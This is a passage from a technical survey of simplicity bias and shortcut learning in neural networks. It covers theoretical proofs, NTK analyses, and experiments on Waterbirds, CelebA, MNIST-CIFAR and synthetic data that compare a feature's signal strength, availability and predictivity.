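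The proof also requires the linear feature to have an absolute value of at least 1, while the other features take values such as −1, 0 and 1. Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for the *lazy* regime, in which the weights barely move and a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another. That result covers only one special dataset, in which the linear feature has an absolute value of at least 7. Neither theorem shows that a network will rely on a simple feature rather than a complex one with a stronger signal.

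For their experiments they passed photographs through a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which turns each image into 2,048 numbers, and trained a network with 100 hidden units on those numbers. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. These are the results in the rich regime, in percent:

| Dataset | Directions kept | Accuracy | Accuracy with all other directions scrambled | New network without the kept directions |
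|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 71.9 |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 99.0 |

On Waterbirds, three of the 2,048 directions almost entirely determine the network's answer, although the remaining directions predict the label almost as well. The method does not show whether the three directions encode the bird, the background or a mixture. The pretrained network had also already arranged the photographs so that simple rules worked. When Morwani and colleagues trained deeper networks on the same pretrained features, the weights still concentrated in fewer directions, but less so in the early layers.

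### Data that no linear rule separates

Both sets of proofs require one feature that lets a linear rule classify the data perfectly. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, drop that requirement. Their networks have one hidden layer of slightly smoothed ReLU units and weights that start very close to zero.

While the weights are tiny, all *n* examples pull equally hard and the hidden units do not affect each other. Each unit follows a function of its own direction *v*:

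*G*(*v*) = (1/2*n*) Σ *yᵢ* ReLU(*v*·*xᵢ*)

*G* measures how well a unit's response agrees with the labels. A unit with a positive output weight grows exponentially at rate *G* and rotates towards directions where *G* is larger. A unit with a negative output weight does the same for −*G*. The units that reach the best directions grow so much larger than the rest that the others hardly affect the output. The number of best directions depends on the data, not on the number of units in the network.

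On the three-point slab data, a unit that points along the linear feature has *G* = 1/4 and a unit that points along the slab has *G* = 1/8. The slab unit starts out growing half as fast, and it turns towards the linear feature as it grows. Here *G* and the piece count rank the two features in the same order, but they can differ. If the slab's values were three times as large, its *G* would be 3/8 and the slab would have the advantage, though it would still need two cut-offs. In this theory, a feature's advantage depends on how strongly one hidden unit can correlate with the label, and the feature's complexity is only part of that.

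Tsoy and Konstantinov then analyse the limit of training on an XOR-like pattern, with positive examples near 1 and −1 on one axis and negative examples near 1 and −1 on another. *G* and −*G* together have four best directions, one towards each cluster. All the network's weight ends up in those four directions, provided that a network with only four units behaves the same way. They checked that assumption by simulation but did not prove it.

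### How extreme the bias is

Shah and colleagues call the bias extreme because scrambling the complex features does not change the network's output, but the network can still contain some trace of those features. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR, in which each digit always appeared with the same kind of object. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's last layer, using new images in which digit and object were unrelated. The classifier identified the object up to about 45 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing and about 90 percent for a network trained only on the object photographs.

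Longer training made this worse. With a mild penalty on large weights, the linear classifier's accuracy fell by about 8 points between epochs 64 and 256. Without the penalty, its accuracy did not fall, but it needed weights about 50 times as large. The last layer still contained the information about the object, but that signal had become very weak compared with the digit's. Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest stopping training early or keeping the network closer to the lazy regime, but warn that either could lower accuracy on ordinary test data.

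Their theory assumes tiny starting weights, but the bias does not seem to need them. Shah and colleagues scaled the starting weights of a fully connected network by factors from 0.1 to 10, and it relied only on the linear feature every time. The network's earlier training mattered more. They blended random weights with the weights of a network that had learned to use 7-slab features, then trained the blend on data with a linear feature. The result relied only on the linear feature when the slab-trained network made up less than half of the blend, but kept some reliance on the slabs when the share was larger. Even the pure slab-trained network began to use the linear feature, perhaps because its loss was not quite zero at the start.

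Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, should favour wide margins and so lead the network to use more features. Shah and colleagues tried it on data with ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab features, and gave the 7-slab features gaps three times as wide. A classifier that used all twenty features could withstand changes of size up to 0.62, compared with 0.30 for one that used only the 5-slab features. The networks learned to withstand changes of up to about 0.25 using only the 5-slab features. Once the changes reached 0.30, training failed and accuracy fell to chance. On MNIST-CIFAR, they write that adversarially trained networks still ignored the photograph. Their table lists accuracies near 50 percent under "CIFAR10-randomized", which would mean the networks relied on the photograph, so the column is probably mislabelled.

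Averaging the outputs of several networks helped only when the features were equally simple. When the data had only 5-slab features, networks with different random starting weights learned different features. With a small training set, each network was about 75 percent accurate, and averaging ten raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. When the data included a noisy linear feature that could give 75 percent accuracy by itself, every network learned that feature and made the same mistakes, so averaging ten did not improve accuracy.

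Morwani and colleagues forced two networks to differ by removing the first network's main directions from the input before training the second. When two networks were trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds, the one that made fewer mistakes shared about 97 percent of them with the other. Removing the directions lowered this overlap to about 85 percent and made the average of the two networks more robust to random noise in the input.

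## Signal strength against predictivity

Features that need only a simple rule often have a strong signal too, as the linear feature did in Shah and colleagues' LMS-5 data, so it can be hard to tell which property a network responds to. Hermann and colleagues separated these properties by building data with two features that need the same simple rule. They could then set each feature's predictivity and signal strength independently.

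### Building the data

Each example has a label *y*, which is 1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, *s* for the shortcut feature and *c* for the core feature. Each number comes from a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on μ in one class and on −μ in the other. Someone who knew only one of the numbers would do best to answer with its sign. A feature's predictivity ρ is therefore the probability that its sign matches the label, which is the area of a standard Gaussian below μ:

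ρ = ½(1 + erf(μ/√2)), or equivalently μ = √2 erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

Here erf is the error function. For a predictivity of 0.90, erf⁻¹(0.80) is about 0.906, so μ is about 1.28. For 0.85, erf⁻¹(0.70) is about 0.733, so μ is about 1.04. Within each class, the two numbers have a covariance of 0.6.

The network never receives *s* and *c* directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = α*sw* + β*cv*

where *w* and *v* are random directions of length 1. The factors α and β are the *amplification* of each feature. Raising α makes the shortcut account for more of the variation in the input but does not change how often its sign matches the label. Only the ratio α/β matters, and Hermann and colleagues raised it as high as 64. At that ratio the core feature accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the variation in the input. The input contains no added noise, though, so a linear rule can still recover both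 numbers exactly.

Their other way to change availability is *nesting*. Before adding the two parts together, they pass one of them through a number of random tanh layers. This preserves the information, but a network has to undo each layer to recover it. Unlike amplification, which changes a feature's strength, nesting changes how much computation it takes to extract the feature.

### Measuring the bias

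After training, Hermann and colleagues test the network on *n* = 900 probes, a 30-by-30 grid of values of *s* and *c* that runs from −3μ to 3μ for each feature. With the network's answers *ŷ* coded as 0 and 1, its reliance on the shortcut is

reliance = (2/*n*) ( |Σ *ŷ* sign(*s*)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*c*)| )

The first sum is large when the network's answers follow the sign of *s*, and the second when they follow the sign of *c*. A network that used only the shortcut would have a reliance of 1, one that used only the core feature would have −1, and one that followed both equally would have 0. The shortcut bias is the difference from the optimal classifier:

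shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

The optimal classifier here is linear discriminant analysis, which finds the best boundary between two Gaussians of the same shape. With a covariance of 0.6, it weights each feature in proportion to that feature's own μ minus 0.6 times the other's. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, these weights are

- shortcut: 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 ≈ 0.27
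- core: 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 ≈ 0.66

The optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. Using the shortcut as well as the core feature raises its accuracy only from 90 to 90.7 percent. On the grid of probes, its answers match the core feature about 92 percent of the time and the shortcut about 58 percent, which gives a reliance of about −0.67.

A network that followed both features equally would therefore have a shortcut bias of 0.67 on these data, so a positive bias alone does not show that a network relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature.

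### When the stronger signal wins

Hermann and colleagues trained each network on 3,200 examples. Their standard network was fully connected, with eight layers of 128 ReLU units, and was trained to minimise squared error over 100 passes through the data. They kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 while varying the shortcut's, and averaged each result over ten runs.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. The optimal classifier treats the features equally in that case, so any positive bias means the network over-relies on the shortcut. With enough amplification, the bias persisted even when the shortcut was less predictive than the core feature. It also persisted when the covariance was changed to 0.4 or 0.8.

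Hermann and colleagues conclude that availability can override predictivity, and they illustrate this with a network whose bias is 0.53. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, that bias would correspond to a reliance of about −0.14. The network would give the shortcut far too much weight but still rely slightly more on the core feature.

They then kept the data fixed and changed the network. With an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, deeper networks had a larger bias. With a ratio of 32 and equal predictivities, two-layer networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than the same network with linear units. The kind of nonlinearity may also matter, since *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that learned activation functions can steer a network towards particular features on images that join a digit to a photograph.

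In the nesting experiment, both features had the same amplification, but only the core feature went through the extra random layers. Averaged over three runs, the networks again relied more on the shortcut. This agrees with the earlier evidence that networks tend to rely on features that need less computation.

### Why the linear networks had little bias

Hermann and colleagues describe linear models as relatively unbiased and derive the contrast with ReLU networks from the neural tangent kernel. A simpler argument explains part of this contrast. When two classes are equally common, the linear rule with the smallest squared error has the same boundary as linear discriminant analysis. A linear network that minimises squared error therefore approaches the optimal classifier if it trains for long enough, whatever the amplification.

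Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a different loss can give a linear model a strong bias. In their data, the core feature always equals the label. The shortcut matches the label 90 percent of the time, and they multiply its value by 10. The other 298 inputs are noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with log-loss, the usual loss for classifiers, and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but got less than 40 percent of the test examples right.

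When many linear rules separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on log-loss moves towards the one that gives every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest total squared weight. The shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature, so a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut contributes as much to the margin as a weight of 1 on the core feature, but adds only a hundredth as much squared weight. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for about 100 training examples, and the model fits those by using the noise.

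Squared error would not favour that solution, because on the same data it reaches zero only when the core feature has a weight of 1 and everything else has a weight of 0. Depending on the loss, a strong signal can therefore produce a shortcut bias even without a hidden layer. Puli and colleagues also found that losses that discourage very large margins reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks.

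### Size in the image

In an image, the simplest counterpart of amplification is the number of pixels a feature covers. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this with ten features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. They paired the features to make 45 classes, then divided these into nine datasets of five classes so that each feature appeared once in every dataset. One class in a dataset might contain a plus sign and a banded texture, and another a blue circle and a triangle.

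They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and tested it on all 45 pairs, most of which combined features from different classes. A feature's preference score is the number of times the network predicted that feature's class, divided by the number of test images containing the feature.

Preference rose roughly linearly with the number of pixels. When Wolff and Wolff then swapped the sizes, so that the largest colour, shape and texture became the smallest and vice versa, the order of preference also reversed. With size controlled, they found no general preference for colour, shape or texture.

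That result seems to conflict with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that networks favour colour over shape and shape over texture. But Wolff and Wolff's features sat side by side, whereas in Hermann and Lampinen's images the colour and texture covered the same object and the shape was its outline, so the features had no separate areas to equalise. Wolff and Wolff's result shows that size can outweigh feature type in simple images, but not that type never matters.

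Properties other than size also affect a network's preference for a feature. When Wolff and Wolff varied the hue of the blue circle from image to image, the network's preference for it fell. Shifting the blue circle's colour towards the green circle's lowered the preference for both. Leaving a feature out of some of its class's training images, which makes it less predictive, also lowered the preference for that feature.

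Wolff and Wolff's experiment with handwritten digits shows that a feature's variability can matter more than its size. They added a single pixel to each digit, at a position that identified the class. A network trained on the full set of digits relied on that pixel and could not classify the digits without it, although a digit covers many more pixels. The pixel was the same for every digit in a class, while the digits themselves varied in form. As Wolff and Wolff restricted the training set to digits increasingly close to their class average, the network relied more on the digits and eventually ignored the pixel.

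They summarise their results in a formula, preference = signal − noise, in which noise includes variability, overlap with other classes and lack of predictivity. The formula has no coefficients, so it cannot be used to calculate how many extra pixels would make up for a given amount of variability.

Hermann and colleagues ran a stricter version of the size experiment. Each image contained a circle and a square at random positions, and the colour of each shape gave the value of one hidden feature. Since both features were colours, the main difference between them was the size of the shape. The square covered about 400 of the image's 50,176 pixels, and the circle covered between one and five times as many. When the two features were equally predictive, a ResNet-18's shortcut bias grew with the size of the circle. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased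 towards the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's.

### Size in the texture test

Wolff and Wolff also used pixel counts to question the evidence for texture bias, since the texture in Geirhos and colleagues' test images extends beyond the object. They changed those images and showed them to the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, without retraining it:

| Test images | Answers that match the shape rather than the texture (percent) | Images that the network assigned to either class (percent) |
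|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4 | 65.8 |
| Background masked | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Background masked, object at half size | 87.7 | 57.1 |
| Background masked, object at quarter size | 89.1 | 42.7 |

Masking the background was enough to turn a large majority for texture into a majority for shape. Shrinking the object increased the share for shape further. Wolff and Wolff attribute this to geometry, because the textured area falls with the square of the object's size, while the length of the outline falls only in proportion to it. In the last row, though, the answers for more than half of the images matched neither cue, so the high shape score is based on a minority of them.

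Since the network stayed the same, which cue determines its answer in this test depends partly on how much of each cue the experimenter puts in the picture. This supports the objections of Burgert and colleagues, who conclude from their own suppression tests that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. It does not show why the network learned either cue, because the training images stayed the same.

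### Backgrounds and smiles

Hermann and colleagues next tested whether the same pattern holds for real photographs. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 1,200 Waterbirds images, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. They tested the networks on images where bird and background supported the same label and on images where the two conflicted.

As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on the matching images and fell on the conflicting ones. If an optimal classifier were given both features, its accuracy would change far less because, as in the XOR task, it would rely on the more reliable feature when the two conflicted. Networks trained to label CelebA faces as "attractive" were similarly oversensitive to whether the person was smiling.

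To find out what made the background so influential, Hermann and colleagues altered it in the training images and measured accuracy on birds against conflicting backgrounds. They made six kinds of change and trained at least 500 networks for each:

| Change | Range |
|---|---|
| Enlarging the bird, which shrinks the background | bird size from 5 to 95 percent |
| Masking the background | one to eight cells of a 3-by-3 grid |
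| Removing the background's colour | colour or greyscale |
| Blurring the background | from full detail down to 2 cycles per image |
| Adding independent noise to each pixel | amplitude from 0 to 255 |
| Adding noise with cloud-like patches | several intensities |

Accuracy on the birds rose as the background became smaller, more heavily masked, blurrier or noisier, and was higher with greyscale backgrounds than with coloured ones. Maps of which pixels influenced the answer likewise showed that the network responded mainly to the background at a bird size of 40 percent and mainly to the bird at 80 percent.

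To test whether a network that has already learned about birds is less susceptible, Hermann and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer on the altered images. Pretraining helped, but the network was still sensitive to the background changes. Because the lower layers were frozen, these changes can only have affected how the last layer weighted features the network already had.

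### Strength and predictivity on the same images

Few experiments on photographs vary both properties over a wide range. One that does is by Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph, with a different texture for each of the ten classes. They varied the strength of the overlay and, separately, how often the texture matched the object's class. They then fitted linear classifiers to seven frozen representations, including raw pixels and the features of pretrained convolutional networks and transformers. On test images where the texture and the object pointed to different classes, the classifiers chose the texture's class this often, in percent:

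| Overlay strength | Texture matches 10% of labels (chance) | Texture matches 75% | Texture matches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.3 | 18.9 | 60.3 |
| 0.25 | 4.3 | 24.9 | 78.6 |
| 0.35 | 4.9 | 29.3 | 85.5 |
| 0.50 | 5.6 | 34.3 | 90.3 |

Signal strength and predictivity both matter, and they interact. A stronger overlay made almost no difference when the texture carried no information about the label, but it added 30 percentage points when the texture was perfectly predictive. At 75 percent predictivity, the classifiers still chose the object's class slightly more often (38.3 percent) than the texture's, even with the strongest overlay.

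A stronger overlay also hides more of the object. With an uninformative texture, accuracy on the objects fell from 70.4 percent at the weakest overlay setting to 52.0 percent at the strongest. Some of the shift towards texture in the other columns therefore probably comes from a weaker core feature. Park and colleagues also held the representations fixed, so the experiment measures which features a new classifier picks out of them, not which features a network learns from the start.

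### Is availability independent of what it explains?

Hermann and colleagues also describe availability as whatever makes a model likely to use a feature "more so than a purely statistical account would predict". This defines availability by the behaviour it is meant to explain.

The experiments with hidden features avoid the problem because Hermann and colleagues chose the amplification and nesting before they trained any network. The networks could have ignored both, and the linear networks largely did ignore amplification. Amplification is also the cleanest of the manipulations. Rescaling a feature destroys no information and leaves the optimal classifier unchanged, so any change in bias as the ratio rises must come from how the network learns. Changing the size of the circle is nearly as clean, because the circle's colour predicts the label equally well whether the circle is large or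 small.

The changes to the Waterbirds backgrounds only partly separate signal strength from predictivity. Hermann and colleagues set these changes in advance, but most of them remove information as well as making it harder to extract. Greyscale removes the blue of the sea, and a heavy blur may leave too little detail to tell a lake from a forest. The stated predictivity is how often the type of background matches the bird, so it stays the same even if nobody could identify the background from the remaining pixels. Even an optimal classifier would rely less on the background if it had only those pixels. Enlarging the bird has a different drawback, because it strengthens the core feature while weakening the shortcut.

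The first result on Waterbirds and CelebA does not meet the standard at all. Hermann and colleagues observed that the networks relied on backgrounds and smiles more than predictivity could justify, and inferred that these features must be more available. That inference only labels the unexplained part of the networks' behaviour. Only the later changes to the background suggested a possible cause.

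Other definitions have the same problem. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines one feature as a shortcut relative to another if the model makes more errors of a certain kind on pairs of inputs that differ in the first feature but share the second. This definition measures what a trained model did, but it cannot also explain why.

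Measuring how easily a feature can be extracted from a trained network may also be circular, though less obviously. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, identified 10,000 features in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and scored each one's complexity by how many layers it took before a linear probe could read it. The features that most influenced the network's answers tended to be simple. Fel and colleagues found no such pattern after only one pass through the training data, but as training continued, the most influential features became readable at earlier layers. A feature may therefore be easy to extract from a trained network partly because the network relies on it.

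Measures that do not use the trained network's outputs, such as decodability in the untrained network, avoid this problem. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose scoring a feature by how closely it aligns with the top eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, sets availability in advance by giving each feature a string of bits, with longer strings for features that should be harder to learn.

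Paren suggests that the rival measures probably correlate strongly outside carefully constructed data, because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a feature. That account doesn't explain the effect of amplification well, because multiplying a feature by 64 barely changes the amount of information needed to describe it but can greatly change how much a network relies on it.

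## Learning speed, and why early features keep their lead

Multiplying a feature by 64 adds no information to the input, but a network learns the amplified feature sooner. For some networks, researchers can use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to calculate how much sooner. Learning a feature sooner does not guarantee that it will still dominate when training ends, because a network can come to rely on a feature it learned late.

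### How the kernel sets the speed

The NTK, written *K*(*x*, *x*′), measures how much a training step on *x*′ changes the output on *x*. It is computed by multiplying, for each weight, the sensitivity of the output on *x* to that weight by the sensitivity of the output on *x*′, then adding up the products. In a very wide network with suitably scaled starting weights, *K* barely changes during training, so the theory treats it as fixed.

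For *n* training examples, the kernel values form an *n*-by-*n* matrix *K*. Let *r* be the list of errors, each a label minus the network's output. Under squared loss, every example pulls on the weights in proportion to its own error, so with learning rate η the errors change at the rate

d*r*/d*t* = −η*Kr*

Each error therefore depends on all the others. Eigenvectors untangle them. An eigenvector *v* of *K* is a pattern of *n* numbers, one per training example, that *K* only rescales: *Kv* = λ*v*. The factor λ is the eigenvalue. The part of the error that lies along *v* shrinks at a rate proportional to itself, which gives

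error along *v* at time *t* = e^(−ηλ*t*) × error along *v* at the start

Suppose the training set is two photographs, and the kernel is 1 between each photograph and itself and 0.8 between the two. The pattern (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.8 and the pattern (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.2. If the photographs have the same label, the error lies along (1, 1) and shrinks nine times as fast as it would if they had opposite labels. When η*t* reaches 3, less than 1 percent of the error remains if the labels match and 55 percent if they are opposite.

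In a larger dataset, a pattern that gives similar inputs the same value has a large eigenvalue. Two Waterbirds photographs with the same kind of background have many similar pixels, so a network should quickly learn to separate water from land. Researchers call the tendency to learn large-eigenvalue patterns first *spectral bias*.

Li and colleagues link these patterns to the data. They prove that the leading eigenvectors of a simplified kernel for a two-layer ReLU network are close to those of the matrix of inner products between inputs. A shortcut that accounts for much of the variation in the images therefore tends to have a large eigenvalue. Their bound is loose when many inputs are similar, as photographs often are.

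They also calculate the effect of random noise of strength σ on that matrix. A direction of strength β disappears from the leading eigenvectors if β is at most σ. If β is larger, the squared overlap between the true direction and the recovered one approaches 1 − σ²/β², which is 0.89 at β = 3σ but only 0.31 at β = 1.2σ. The same noise can therefore leave a strong shortcut nearly intact and obscure a weaker core feature. In their experiment on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the class, adding noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, although the noise carried no information about the label.

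### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

Lim and colleagues apply this theory to data that fall into clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. Their network is linear, so its kernel is the inner product of two inputs. They also assume unlimited data, so the eigenvectors become *eigenfunctions*, which assign a value to every possible input.

Cluster *k* contains a share π*ₖ* of the examples and has mean μ*ₖ* and variance σ*ₖ*² in every direction. Let *s* be the average variance, Σπ*ₖ*σ*ₖ*². If the cluster means are at right angles, each cluster has its own eigenfunction, which measures how far an input extends in the direction of that cluster's mean. Its eigenvalue, and the size of the weight that the network gives it after training on squared loss, are

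λ*ₖ* = *s* + π*ₖ*‖μ*ₖ*‖²

*wₖ* = π*ₖ*‖μ*ₖ*‖ / (*s* + π*ₖ*‖μ*ₖ*‖²)

where ‖μ*ₖ*‖ is the length of the mean. Both quantities grow with the cluster's share. For two clusters with shares of 0.95 and 0.05 and means of length 1, the formulas give:

| Variance within clusters | Eigenvalues | Ratio | Final weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.45 and 0.55 | 2.6 | 0.66 and 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 and 0.06 | 16 | 0.99 and 0.83 | 1.2 |

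Learning a direction much faster does not by itself give it a lasting lead. When the variance is small, the network learns the large cluster's direction 16 times as fast, but the final weights are nearly equal. When the variance is large, it learns that direction only 2.6 times as fast, but the final weights differ by a factor of seven.

The early feature keeps its lead because of the spread within the clusters. Any weight on a direction also adds that direction's random variation to the output for every example. If the direction helps with only 5 percent of the examples, this added variation offsets most of the benefit. When the variance within the clusters is 0.5, the resulting rule classifies about 92 percent of the large cluster correctly but only 58 percent of the small one. When the variance is 0.01, it classifies nearly all of both clusters correctly.

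These final weights give the lowest average squared error of any linear rule on data with the same mix of clusters. Much of the imbalance in the first row reflects how rare the small cluster is, so it is not shortcut bias as Hermann and colleagues define it.

Lim and colleagues confirmed the role of variance with a two-layer ReLU network and four clusters in a plane. The decision boundary tilted to fit the larger clusters when the variance was large, and depended only on the clusters' positions when the variance was very small.

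They list as a limitation that a longer mean raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight. A feature with larger values needs less weight to have the same effect, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. The output at the centre of the cluster is *wₖ*‖μ*ₖ*‖, which keeps rising towards 1 as the mean gets longer.

### Measuring availability with the kernel

For real networks, Lim and colleagues turn the idea into a score. Let *g* be the list of labels, 1 or −1, that a candidate feature would assign to the training images. The feature's availability is

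*A* = *g*ᵀ*Kg* / (‖*g*‖²‖*K*‖)

where ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared kernel values. The score is high when *g* lines up with the eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues.

They tested this on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. For each dataset, they defined a "shortcut label" that matched the trained network's majority answer on each group of test images. On Waterbirds, this label was "waterbird" only for waterbirds over water, which is correct for 98.7 percent of the training images. On CelebA, it was "blond" only for blond women, which is correct for 99.1 percent.

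The shortcut labels were less predictive than the true labels but slightly more available. After 1,000 training steps with squared loss, the gap in availability was 0.018 on Waterbirds and 0.026 on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the networks' test answers matched the shortcut label about 83 percent of the time and the true label 82 percent of the time. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3 and 95.1 percent.

This is weak evidence that availability predicts reliance. Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels after seeing the networks' answers, so the labels were bound to match them closely. They also computed the kernel from a pretrained network partway through training, so the kernel already reflected some of what the network had learned.

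Their experiment with patches on handwritten digits avoids the first problem because they chose the shortcut in advance. As they enlarged the patch from one pixel to 7 by 7 pixels, its availability to a two-layer network rose. On images of cats and dogs in which the animal's colour predicted the label, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied more on the shortcut label, while a pretrained one relied more on the true label. The availability scores mostly showed the same reversal.

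The availability score also failed when Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40 percent and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. The background scored as less available than the true label, but the network's answers followed the background more closely. The network had begun by labelling every image a landbird, which is correct for 78 percent of the training set. This constant answer is easy to learn, and the true label matches it more often than the background label does. The true label therefore got a high availability score for a reason unrelated to recognising birds.

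### A formula for the trade-off

Hermann and colleagues use the NTK to predict when a network will favour a stronger signal over a more predictive one. Their theory covers very wide two-layer networks and data like those in their experiments, in which each feature *i* has amplification *aᵢ* and a class mean of μ*ᵢ* or −μ*ᵢ*. They assume that the examples in each class lie very close to its centre, which is (*a*₁μ₁, *a*₂μ₂) for one class and (−*a*₁μ₁, −*a*₂μ₂) for the other. They also replace the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation.

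Under these assumptions, the linear network's kernel has one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. This eigenfunction is proportional to *a*₁μ₁*x*₁ + *a*₂μ₂*x*₂. The ReLU network's kernel has two such eigenfunctions, this one and another that takes the same value at *x* and −*x*.

To measure sensitivity, they rescale one feature slightly, compute how well the new prediction function lines up with the old one, and take derivatives. In the linear network, rescaling a feature only multiplies the single eigenfunction by a constant, and their measure ignores such constants. The linear network is therefore equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. In the ReLU network, rescaling changes the proportions in which the two eigenfunctions mix. The network's sensitivities to the two features agree up to the eighth derivative and first differ at the ninth, where the difference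 has the same sign as

*a*₁²μ₁² − *a*₂²μ₂²

Suppose feature 1 is the shortcut and has the larger amplification. The theory then predicts a bias towards it when *a*₁μ₁ is greater than *a*₂μ₂, or equivalently when

*a*₁/*a*₂ > μ₂/μ₁

For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the means are about 1.04 and 1.28, so the tipping ratio is about 1.24. The table gives the ratio for other shortcuts when the core feature's predictivity is 0.90.

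| Shortcut's predictivity | Amplification ratio at which the bias changes sides |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.24 |
| 0.80 | 1.52 |
| 0.70 | 2.44 |
| 0.60 | 5.06 |

The ratios at which a bias appears in experiments may differ from these. The theorem covers a network with two very wide layers, while the standard network in the experiments has eight layers of 128 units. The experiments also compare the network's answers with those of an optimal classifier, whereas the theorem compares the network's sensitivity to one feature with its sensitivity to the other. The theorem gives the direction of a difference but not its practical size, and a difference that first appears in the ninth derivative may be tiny.

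The theory also does not fully separate predictivity from availability. A mean of 1.04 corresponds to a predictivity of 0.85 only if the feature's variance within each class is 1. If the variance is close to zero, as the theorem assumes, both features predict the label almost perfectly whatever their means. The formula then depends only on the products *aᵢ*μ*ᵢ*, which are the distances of the class centres from zero along each axis.

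The result for linear networks depends heavily on how one measures bias. Because *xᵢ* is the hidden feature value multiplied by *aᵢ*, the linear eigenfunction gives that value a weight of *aᵢ*²μ*ᵢ*. With an amplification ratio of 64 and equal predictivities, it weights the shortcut 4,096 times as heavily as the core feature. A linear model that starts from zero weights has exactly this imbalance after its first training step. The low bias that Hermann and colleagues measured in linear networks appears only later, as training fits the directions with small eigenvalues.

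### Why the lead lasts under cross-entropy

Under cross-entropy (log-loss), an example with label *y* of 1 or −1 and output *f* has a loss of log(1 + e^(−*yf*)), and its gradient with respect to the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e^(*yf*)). The product *yf* is the example's margin, which is positive when the answer is correct.

| Margin | Force |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.0025 |

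Once the shortcut has raised an example's margin to 4, the example contributes less than 4 percent of its original gradient to every other feature. Features that the network learns early therefore reduce the error that would have trained the rest. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) call this *gradient starvation*. They rank features by a measure of strength that, as Hermann and colleagues point out, combines predictivity with availability.

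The simplest case is a linear model with two perfectly predictive features, where the shortcut's values are ten times as large as the core feature's. Every training step adds ten times as much to the shortcut's weight. Since its values are also ten times as large, the shortcut contributes 100 times as much to the output, or about 99 percent of it. Further training increases both contributions but keeps their ratio the same. This ratio does not depend on using cross-entropy, because the loss scales the updates to both weights by the same factor.

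Cross-entropy matters when the shortcut is sometimes wrong. It led Puli and colleagues' linear model to use a strong shortcut and fit the exceptions with noise, because that gave large margins for little total weight. The loss keeps falling as margins grow but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, a tenfold increase in the weights raises these to 10 and 20, and the first example then contributes about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as the second. The examples with the smallest margins therefore determine the direction of further training.

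Pezeshki and colleagues proposed penalising large outputs by adding (*c*/2)*f*² to the loss, which should help if large margins are the problem. For a single example, the margin that minimises the loss is then about 1.6 when *c* is 0.1 and about 0.4 when *c* is 1. Increasing the margin further raises the loss, so the examples that the shortcut gets right stop increasing its weight once they reach that point.

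Lim and colleagues reply that shortcuts can dominate even with this penalty. In the linear network they consider, the outputs shrink towards zero as *c* becomes very large. Near zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output has size of about one half for every example. The ratio between the weights approaches the one squared loss would give, which is still about seven to one in the example with a variance of 0.5. If the original loss is squared error, the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so the decision boundary does not move.

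The toy network with four clusters behaved this way, and its boundary under a strong penalty matched the one under squared loss. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the ResNet-18 favoured the shortcut label by about the same narrow margin under cross-entropy, squared loss and the penalised loss.

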